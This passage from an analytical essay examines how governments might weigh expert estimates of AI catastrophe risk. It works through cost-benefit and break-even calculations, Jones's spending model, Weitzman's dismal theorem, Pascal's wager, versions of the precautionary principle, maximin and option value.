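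The previous arguments about flawed safety reports suggest that hardly anyone could demonstrate a probability that low, so such limits may be impossible to apply. Kent concedes that a policy which forbade most human activity would need revising. He is more convincing when he says that officials should agree on a limit before an experiment and let experts with no stake in it do the checking, as space agencies did for asteroids. His calculation also shows that people's acceptance of one-in-a-million risks to themselves does not justify a one-in-a-million risk to all of humanity.

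### How far the record supports the premise

A technology with a 5% chance of catastrophe would fail almost any standard from these cases, if the stated probabilities are taken at face value. That chance is about 17,000 times the risk that Compton reportedly accepted in wartime, and 2.5 million times the limit that Dar's group called safe. The highest acceptable risk that AI Impacts found came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he might accept up to 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. A government that believed the 5% figure would probably think it had to do something.

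These cases give much less support to the claim that governments reliably act on such warnings. In none of them did a government force an unwilling company to stop because experts saw a small chance of global catastrophe. The government was funding the bomb and RHIC itself, and it relied on scientists who had an interest in the projects going ahead. Scientists working on gene splicing stopped before the government acted. OSHA did impose a costly rule on private industry, but it had evidence that workers had died, and it still lost in court until it quantified the risk.

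Governments may have been wrong to behave this way. Kent thinks the US government authorised RHIC on a badly flawed analysis, and he makes a good case. But governments have not really made a habit of regulating products with these odds, so an advocate can't assume that they would regulate any such product. Their past conduct is a precedent for warning people, investigating and attaching safety conditions when a danger is credible but unproven. An advocate who wants to stop a technology needs a separate argument that the loss it might cause outweighs what people would give up.

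## Weighing the expected loss against the cost of regulating

The usual way to make that argument is cost-benefit analysis, which converts the harm that a rule prevents into money and compares it with what the rule costs. A rule is worth having if

r × p × L > C.

Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, *r* is the share of that probability the rule removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the rule's full cost, including whatever benefits people forgo because of it. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, and the *risk reduction* is *r* × *p*. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives

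p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the rule pays for itself. Suppose a dam would cause $500 million of damage if it burst, and a $3 million repair would halve the chance of a burst. The break-even probability is 3 / (0.5 × 500), or 1.2%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 2% and one who thinks it is 10% should both recommend the repair, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

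The probability in the formula should be the chance of catastrophe without the rule, but some forecasters give lower figures because they expect governments to act. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doubts that anyone can define what the danger from AI would be if nobody tried to reduce it, because companies work to make their systems controllable simply to sell them.

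### The value of a statistical life

US agencies use the *value of a statistical life* to express *L* in money. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to save, on average, one life. This figure describes what people pay for small improvements in their own safety, not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

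Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or infer it from what they do, such as buying bicycle helmets. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since) now sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department attributes the whole rise to prices and real incomes, so the official loss from the same number of deaths grew by more than half in 13 years.

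### A worked example

The United States has about 340 million people. At $14.2 million per life, the loss if all of them died would be about $4,800 trillion. This figure leaves out people in other countries, future generations and property.

The value of a rule that would remove 1% of the risk depends on *p*. If *p* is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth about $2.4 trillion. If *p* is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure for extinction by 2100, the same rule is worth about $183 billion. If the rule cost $10 billion, it would break even at a *p* of about 0.021%, or 1 in 4,800. Both estimates are well above that, so a legislator wouldn't have to decide which group to believe.

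The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for any AI rule. The next table shows what happens if the rule works less well.

| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Benefit if *p* is 5% | Benefit if *p* is 0.38% | Break-even probability of a $10 billion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.4 trillion | $183 billion | 0.021% |
| 0.1% | $241 billion | $18 billion | 0.21% |
| 0.01% | $24 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.1% |
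| 0.001% | $2.4 billion | $0.2 billion | 21% |

The choice of survey changes the verdict only in the third row. It matters when *r* is between about 0.004% and 0.055%. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 13, but reasonable people could easily disagree about *r* by a factor of a thousand, or about whether it is positive. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk. If they are right about a given rule, *r* is negative and no value of *p* can justify the rule.

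The loss is almost as uncertain. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, *L* would be $480 trillion, and every break-even probability in the table would be ten times as high. The 5% figure also includes permanent disempowerment, which has no official dollar value.

The expected loss also depends on when the catastrophe would happen, because agencies discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. They have used annual rates from 2% to 7%. At 7%, a life saved in fifty years counts for about a twenty-ninth of a life saved today, compared with more than a third at 2%. The question behind the 5% had no deadline, so an analyst could shrink *L* by a factor of 29 by assuming a catastrophe fifty years away and a 7% rate. That would lower the expected loss more than replacing the researchers' 5% with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

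### A fuller test with official methods

Few people have tried to do a full cost-benefit analysis of preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley do one in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for a package of US spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates published by the philosopher Toby Ord to derive a 17% chance of such an event in the next century and a 1.85% chance in the next decade.

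They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe over that period by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, and discount the total at 7% for ten years. The benefit comes to $646 billion, which exceeds the cost. With what they consider more reasonable assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

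The result depends a good deal on the value placed on a life. Health economists often count years of healthy life instead of lives, and at $100,000 a year the conservative estimate of the benefit falls to $412 billion, only just above the cost. American researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000 a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider out of date. At that value, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth.

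The estimated risk reduction is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They call this a low bar, but it implies that the package would remove about a twentieth of the decade's total risk, which seems less modest. Even on the $646 billion valuation, the package must prevent a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600 to cover its cost, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

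They have a stronger argument for the pandemic part. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. That calculation doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. AI has no such record of disasters yet, but an advocate could make a similar case for a testing rule if it also prevented smaller and more frequent accidents.

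### A loss larger than the nation's wealth

A total of $4.8 quadrillion is about 167 years of American output and many times what everything in the country would sell for, so nobody could pay it. This seems to prove that the method has gone wrong, and for some rules it has.

The trouble comes from applying a value based on small risks to much larger ones. Economists typically study what people pay to avoid a risk of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid that risk can't pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, because she doesn't have that much money. As the risk grows, the payments cut into what she needs to live on, so the amount she will pay per unit of risk has to fall.

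The $10 billion rule in the worked example stays fairly close to the range where the value makes sense. It removes 1% of a 5% risk, which lowers each American's chance of death by 1 in 2,000. The benefit is about $7,100 per person, and the cost is about $29. The quadrillions appear only because the arithmetic multiplies by the whole population before it multiplies by a small probability. But the formula would value a ban that removed the entire 5% risk at $710,000 per person, which is more than eight years of output per person. The simple inequality is therefore more trustworthy for modest rules than for drastic ones.

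### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones deals with this problem by accounting for people's limited income. He begins with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output while responding to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but it gives a sense of what people will sacrifice. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones points out that this sum shouldn't be judged against a single year's income, because it protects perhaps 40 more years of life and people could spread the payment over a decade or two.

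In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of her present consumption. Jones puts it at 180, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national output could be worthwhile.

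For his main results Jones lets η depend on how much has already been spent. His baseline has four important assumptions:

- The risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and it arrives after ten years.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of it.
- Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the baseline case, with an initial risk of 1%, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if the calculation also counts just one future generation of the same size as the present one.

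Jones also ran the model 10 million times with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third of them.

Those zeros matter as much as the average. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by the value of the lives at stake exceeds 1. At the baseline the product is 3. If the spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the right budget would drop from 15.8% of output to zero even though the danger was the same. By the same approximation, with everything else at the baseline, the break-even risk over the next ten years is about a third of 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is only slightly higher, and it covers the whole period to 2100.

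Jones has no data on how well money reduces AI risk, so he picks ranges that seem plausible, and the 8.1% is an average over those assumptions. The result still shows that someone who cares only about people now alive can have good reason to spend heavily on safety. It is little help in judging a pause, because Jones takes the growth that AI brings as given and asks only how much of the proceeds to spend on safety.

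Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a bolder conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year for safety, even on the low estimates of danger associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and that present spending is therefore far too low. But they compare a world with risky AI to one in which people have bought complete safety, which means setting *r* at 100% in the terms used here. Their result is therefore an estimate of what complete safety would be worth if people could buy it.

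### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far *L* has been a fixed number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be, they can outweigh everything else in the calculation. He called this result a "dismal theorem".

1. Let people's consumption today be 1 and their future consumption be e^Y, so that a very negative *Y* means ruin. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. Weitzman writes its value in today's terms as M = βe^(−ηY), where β discounts the future and η (a different quantity from Jones's) measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth.
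2. Suppose *Y* follows a bell curve with a known average μ and a known spread *s*. The average value of *M* is then β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
3. In practice people have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations, *n*. Allowing for mistakes in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with *fat tails*, in which the probability of an extreme *Y* shrinks only like a power of its size, |Y|^−(n+k). The number *k* stands for what people knew beforehand.
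4. As *Y* falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, and exponential growth eventually outruns any power. The average value of *M* is therefore infinite, however large *n* is.

Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst possible future. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by adding a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tying it to a quantity like the value of a statistical life. If survival is worth 100 times present consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit there is worth about 10,000 units now. If survival is worth 1,000 times present consumption, the floor is 0.1%, and the extra unit is worth about a million. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends heavily on the value of survival, which nobody knows.

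The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He credits Weitzman with an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In the steps above, the average stays finite if the tail is thin enough, or if the value of an extra unit stops rising at some level of misery.

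Weitzman had conceded in the original article that an analyst can always remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting the harm, but he objected that the cut-off then determines the answer. He seems right, and Nordhaus also seems right that this does not justify treating every imaginable disaster as infinitely important. Weitzman himself wanted to judge case by case. In 2009 he included "runaway computer systems" in a list of nightmare scenarios, and said that he intuitively ranked climate change well above the others.

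Extinction fits the inequality more easily than Weitzman's open-ended damages do, because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive. The theorem's practical warning still applies if we count future generations. Kent imagines 10 billion people at a time, each living about a century, for the next billion years. Destroying the Earth would then mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at any one time. He also asks who suffers a loss if those future people are never born. An analyst who can't answer that question could misestimate *L* by a factor of ten million.

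### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite and belief requires only a finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI debate. By this reasoning, they write, if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

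At $14.2 million each, Kent's 10¹⁷ lives are worth about $1.4 × 10²⁴. By the inequality, a $10 billion rule would then be worth having if it lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 140 trillion. Nobody could tell whether a rule lowered the chance by that much or raised it by that much. A ban on AI could pass the test, and so could a law forbidding any ban, if its sponsor said that AI might one day save us from a plague. Shulman and Thornley care a great deal about future generations, but they advise their allies not to base government policy on that concern. They give a related reason, that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never accept it.

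One response is to ignore risks below some threshold of probability. Lawyers call such risks *de minimis*, too small to bother with, and Justice Stevens's one-in-a-billion glass of water is an example. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner conjectured that people already behave this way and might demand no compensation for bearing a minuscule risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the legal attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, rejects this behavior as a guide to policy, on the grounds that a human life doesn't lose value when the threat to it becomes less likely. It multiplies an unadjusted $5 million per life by six billion people and gets a loss of $30 quadrillion, before counting any future lives.

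Thresholds have practical difficulties too. Suppose government ignores any risk below one in a million, and a laboratory plans 5,000 experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of disaster. Each experiment falls below the threshold, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 400. Someone would have to decide whether to apply the threshold to each experiment, each laboratory or the whole field, and over what period. A small change in an estimate can also move a risk across the threshold and abruptly change policy, and estimates of rare events are seldom accurate enough to justify that. Weitzman objects that analysts have no good reason to set a small, imprecise probability to exactly zero.

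It is also unclear whether the threshold should apply to the probability of the catastrophe or to the amount by which a rule reduces it. A 5% chance of catastrophe would pass any sensible threshold. But if a rule removes only a hundred-thousandth of that chance, it lowers the risk by one in two million. An advocate who defends such a rule by pointing to the size of the catastrophe is making Pascal's argument, even though the catastrophe itself is fairly likely.

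### Is 5% a Pascalian probability?

Taken at face value, a 5% chance of catastrophe is large enough to take seriously. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. A modest rule can also be justified without astronomical losses. If a $10 billion rule cut the risk by one hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%, it would pay for itself as long as the catastrophe would kill at least 1.4 million Americans, with each life valued at about $14 million.

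Narayanan and Kapoor also object to expected-value reasoning about catastrophes that fall short of extinction. They say that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, and that it would be unwise to adopt them on so little evidence. Their worry about the evidence is sound, but a high expected loss doesn't imply a drastic policy by itself. Such a policy also has a very high *C*, and it needs a large enough *r*.

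Suppose an official dismisses the surveyed experts' 5% as humility bias and puts the risk at one in a million. A rule that removed 1% of that risk would be worth about $48 million, so it would be far from justified at a cost of $10 billion. If its sponsor then defends it by counting trillions of future lives, his argument becomes a version of Pascal's wager, because it relies on enormous stakes to offset a tiny probability.

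Or suppose the official gives the researchers a 1-in-100 chance of being right about the 5%, and otherwise puts the danger at zero. Her overall probability is then 0.05%, more than twice the break-even figure in the worked example. Even a 1-in-240 chance that they are right would be enough to justify the rule, but a 1-in-1,000 chance would not. She has no better basis for choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 than the respondents had for their own number, so the calculation doesn't show that a strong sceptic should support the rule.

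### Working backwards from the cost

When regulators can estimate a rule's cost but not its benefit, they can use *break-even analysis*. They calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then ask whether a benefit that large is plausible. The method's best-known defender is Cass Sunstein, a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. American agencies have used it for security rules, since nobody can state the probability of a terrorist attack. If a screening rule costs $200 million a year and an attack would do $2 billion of damage, the rule has to prevent one attack every ten years to break even. Officials who know about past plots can then argue about whether it would.

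For a catastrophe, it helps to solve for the risk reduction, *r* × *p*, which must exceed *C* / *L*. The $10 billion rule needs a risk reduction of about one in 480,000. A legislator can therefore ask experts whether the rule has at least a one-in-480,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Their answers would still be guesses, but about the rule she is considering rather than the future of AI in general.

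The method is weaker here than for terrorism, where officials can compare the answer with past attacks. With a loss this large, almost any inexpensive rule will seem able to meet its target, even one that does nothing. Governments also can't adopt every rule that passes the test individually, since each one leaves people with less to spend on the next. An agency could guard against both problems by comparing several rules at once and requiring an explanation of how each would work.

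Break-even analysis is more informative about expensive rules. A pause in AI development that cost the United States 1% of its output every year for ten years, or about $2.9 trillion, would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about one in 1,700 (0.06 percentage points) to break even. Someone who accepts the researchers' 5% estimate would have to believe that the pause removes at least 1.2% of the risk, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would have to believe that it removes about 16%, which is much harder to show.

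## Precaution when the probabilities are not trusted

Every calculation in the previous section needs a value of *p*, or at least a guess at how much a rule would lower it. A legislator who trusts neither the researchers' 5% nor the superforecasters' 0.38% may want to decide without either. The *precautionary principle* is supposed to let her do that. It is a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen.

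### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on his analysis. The *damage condition* describes the feared harm. The *knowledge condition* sets how much evidence is needed that an activity would cause that harm. The *remedy* can range from funding research to stopping the activity. Changing any part produces a different principle, so two people who both support "the precautionary principle" may agree on very little. The product analogy has the same structure, with a catastrophe as the harm, expert opinion as the evidence and regulation as the remedy.

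The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* quotes a third, from a 1994 conference on European seas. Under that version, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety can be enough to stop an activity.

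| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Seas at Risk, 1994 | A sufficiently serious worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

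The Rio wording requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a government could take no precautions and still comply, as long as it gave some excuse other than scientific uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept it and still criticise the AI surveys, because they already favour measures that would help even if the danger were negligible. An advocate who wants to halt AI development needs wording closer to the 1994 version.

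Manson considered the extreme case, a "catastrophe principle" under which the bare possibility of a catastrophe is reason enough to act. He compared it to Pascal's wager, which faces the objection that God might punish people who believe in him only to be on the safe side. The catastrophe principle has the same problem, because the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Requiring more evidence removes this problem, but Turner and Hartzell warn that too strict a requirement would stop the principle from applying to the uncertain cases that people wanted it for.

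### When the precaution is also dangerous

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that strong precaution has the same problem with ordinary dangers. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from bad ones but also deprives them of good ones. A strong principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects it because "it leads in no direction at all", rather than because it leads in bad directions.

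One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal by American regulators to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Arsenic allowed under the old limit might have been killing more than 100 people a year, but the new limit might save as few as six. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, so the arsenic rule might itself cause between four and nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists. But a regulator who has to guard against every plausible harm can't ignore the possibility.

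He thinks people overlook such side effects because they consider one danger at a time. The aeroplane question encourages this because it describes the crash in detail but leaves out the reasons for the journey.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that this objection is serious and rejects two easy answers to it. The first is to set a minimum standard of evidence, which is not enough because the harm from a precaution may meet the same standard. The second is to let regulators apply the principle only to the danger under discussion. But a doctor who routinely gives antibiotics before surgery, for example, has no good reason to count the infections she prevents and ignore the resistant bacteria she encourages.

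Steel's own answer is proportionality, which has two parts, according to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that it must favor cheaper precautions over more expensive ones. Suppose a regulator's rule is to restrict anything that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. She would have to close nuclear plants under this rule. But if coal would replace them, the rule would also forbid closing them, because coal could cause a catastrophe through global warming. She would then have to change the remedy, perhaps to safer reactors, or demand better evidence for both dangers, until the conflict disappears.

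Steel's answer seems to work, but it depends heavily on the regulator's judgement of which side effects are plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that if uncertainty is so great, they can't be confident of that either. That is fair, but they don't need to be confident. If they can describe how a ban might cause a catastrophe, and this is as plausible as the danger the ban is meant to prevent, a precautionary case for the ban fails the consistency test. A duty to test systems and disclose the results is easier to defend, because it's hard to see how it would cause one.

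### Maximin

*Maximin* is the most precise version of precaution. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without asking how probable any outcome is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a table like this one, in which higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
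| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who follows maximin picks A, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If she knew that Scenario 1 had a 99% chance of happening, A would be worth 6.99 on average and B 14.9, so her choice would look absurd. It looks much more reasonable if nobody knows the odds and a payoff of 6 means survival and 5 means death.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes a choice devised by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option gets you either $100 or shot. The other gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second without asking about the odds. Gardiner adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to explain when this kind of caution is reasonable:

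1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example, and argues that climate change also meets the conditions for precaution. He says the costs of stabilising emissions would be large but manageable compared with what warming might do.

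In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it would probably make people worse off, but he allows that it may make sense when officials can't assign probabilities. His later article defends maximin against economists who say that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would use it. He replies that they assume people know the odds. A person who turns down near-certain wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is absurdly cautious, but we can't say that about someone who has no idea whether the chance is one in a million or one in two. Sunstein concedes that the economists' objection is stronger when officials know that the probability lies within some low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

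Sunstein also considers the objection that the argument for maximin is trivial, because nobody needs a philosophical principle to see that a precaution is a good idea if it costs almost nothing and prevents a disaster. Steel makes the same complaint about Gardiner's conditions. They describe a case so easy that rival decision rules all lead to the same choice, so they offer little guidance on harder cases. Gardiner can fairly reply that people do refuse cheap precautions on the grounds that there are no firm probabilities, and that his conditions explain why this is a mistake, but this reply doesn't support the case for expensive precautions.

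For expensive precautions, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in benefits or $10 million a year in losses, compared with a ban. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein would probably allow it, since a country can easily absorb $10 million. He also imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything it had on preventing the first and have nothing left for an ordinary hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

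Both sides of the AI debate can quote him. He warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

### Tokson's argument from maximin

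Tokson uses maximin to argue that government should regulate AI now. He writes that a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until people can quantify the costs and benefits. But maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, and reducing the risk of a catastrophe doesn't change the worst outcome. AI might still wipe everyone out under a law like SB 1047, the California bill he supports.

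The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
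|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because the treatment might fail and harm the animals as well. The same reasoning applies if the threat is human extinction instead of a dead lake and the remedy is a modest safety law instead of a chemical. In the worst case, people pay for the law and die anyway, so under strict maximin the right choice is to have no law.

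Tokson clearly doesn't intend this. He could reply that a smaller chance of extinction is a better worst case than a larger one, but comparing the chances requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. According to Steel, Gardiner's version applies only when the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might come close to that if everyone obeyed it, but it would mean giving up a great deal, which violates Gardiner's second condition. Policies that give up less don't guarantee safety, so it's hard to find any AI policy that meets all the conditions.

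Tokson would do better with a different rule, *minimax regret*, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In each column of the table, an option's regret is the best value minus that option's value, or how much worse off you are than if you had guessed right. Adding iron acetate has regrets of 0, 5 and 5, while doing nothing has regrets of 7, 0 and 0, so the rule selects adding iron acetate. It would also select a modest AI law, because passing a useless law is much less regrettable than omitting one that would have saved everybody. Minimax regret also counts the benefits that people would lose under a ban if the technology turned out to be safe. But it would justify almost any cheap measure that someone claimed might prevent extinction, so it needs Gardiner's realism condition too.

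### Can the odds be unknown and the survey still count?

Tokson's use of the experts' 10% is also in tension with maximin, which is for cases where nobody knows the odds. If the figure is reliable enough for a cost-benefit calculation, an official doesn't need maximin, and if it isn't, the official can't say that experts have shown the danger to be 10%. Tokson makes the tension worse by arguing in the same article that people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

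The two claims are compatible if the surveys show only that the risk can't be dismissed. Sunstein describes *bounded uncertainty*, in which people know that a probability lies within some range but have no idea where. An official might conclude from the surveys that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 0.1%, but be unable to tell whether it is 0.1% or 20%. The surveys would then support Gardiner's fourth condition, that the threat is realistic, without undermining his first. Gardiner has to allow rough judgements of probability like this one, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means assigning it a very low probability, as Sunstein notes.

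The surveys are perhaps most useful as evidence that AI catastrophe is not far-fetched, and this seems to be the best reading of Tokson. A specialist who can't tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk may still be able to recognise nonsense. When people worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe could call it impossible. If AI catastrophe were equally far-fetched, we would expect many more AI researchers to say so.

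Even for this purpose, though, a survey is fairly weak evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik considers a threat plausible when scientific arguments support it, such as precedents or a coherent explanation of how it would happen. A questionnaire without reasons provides neither. Tokson's precedents, such as the sorting program that deleted its data, meet Resnik's standard better than the 10% figure does.

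Anyone who adopts this reading also gives up the most striking part of the product analogy, that half of the engineers said 10%, because 2% would have supported the same conclusion. The reading also leaves open how much to sacrifice. If the $10 billion rule from the previous section removes a hundredth of the risk, it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 0.021%. The official who thinks the chance is between 0.1% and 20% can then support the rule without maximin, because her whole range is above that figure. The ten-year pause has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. That is only 0.3% of the risk if the chance is 20%, but about 59% if the chance is 0.1%. She might want to use maximin to decide on the pause, but Gardiner's conditions rule it out because a pause costs so much.

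### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Precaution has a different justification when a mistake would be permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. They showed that even someone who isn't averse to risk should hesitate before doing something irreversible if she expects to learn more.

Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in its first decade and $30 million after that, but would destroy a valley. There is a 25% chance that the valley is worth $80 million and a 75% chance that it is worth nothing, and biologists will know which by the end of the decade.

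1. Building now earns $40 million and destroys a valley worth $20 million on average, for a net gain of $20 million.
2. Never building gains nothing, so a planner who considers only these two choices will build.
3. Waiting loses the first $10 million, but the planner can then build only if the valley turns out to be worthless. That gives a 75% chance of $30 million, or $22.5 million on average.

Waiting is therefore the best choice. Without the biologists' report, waiting would be worth only $10 million, so the report adds $12.5 million, more than the lost income. Economists call this $12.5 million the *option value* of keeping the valley.

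Nobody can undo an extinction, and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't get every copy back. This irreversibility seems to favor delaying AI, but delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If researchers can discover how dangerous advanced systems are only by building and testing them, a complete halt would postpone that discovery too. They might learn more from a slower pace or a limited release.

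Option value can also favour delaying the *rule*. Lifting a ban can't undo the deaths of patients who needed a medicine it held up, and research groups may have broken up or moved abroad by then. Until 2023, White House guidance told American agencies that when uncertainty comes from a lack of data, they might consider deferring a decision until they had more, but that delay has costs too. Sunstein notes that agencies usually can't calculate those costs, because they lack the same information that made them want to wait.

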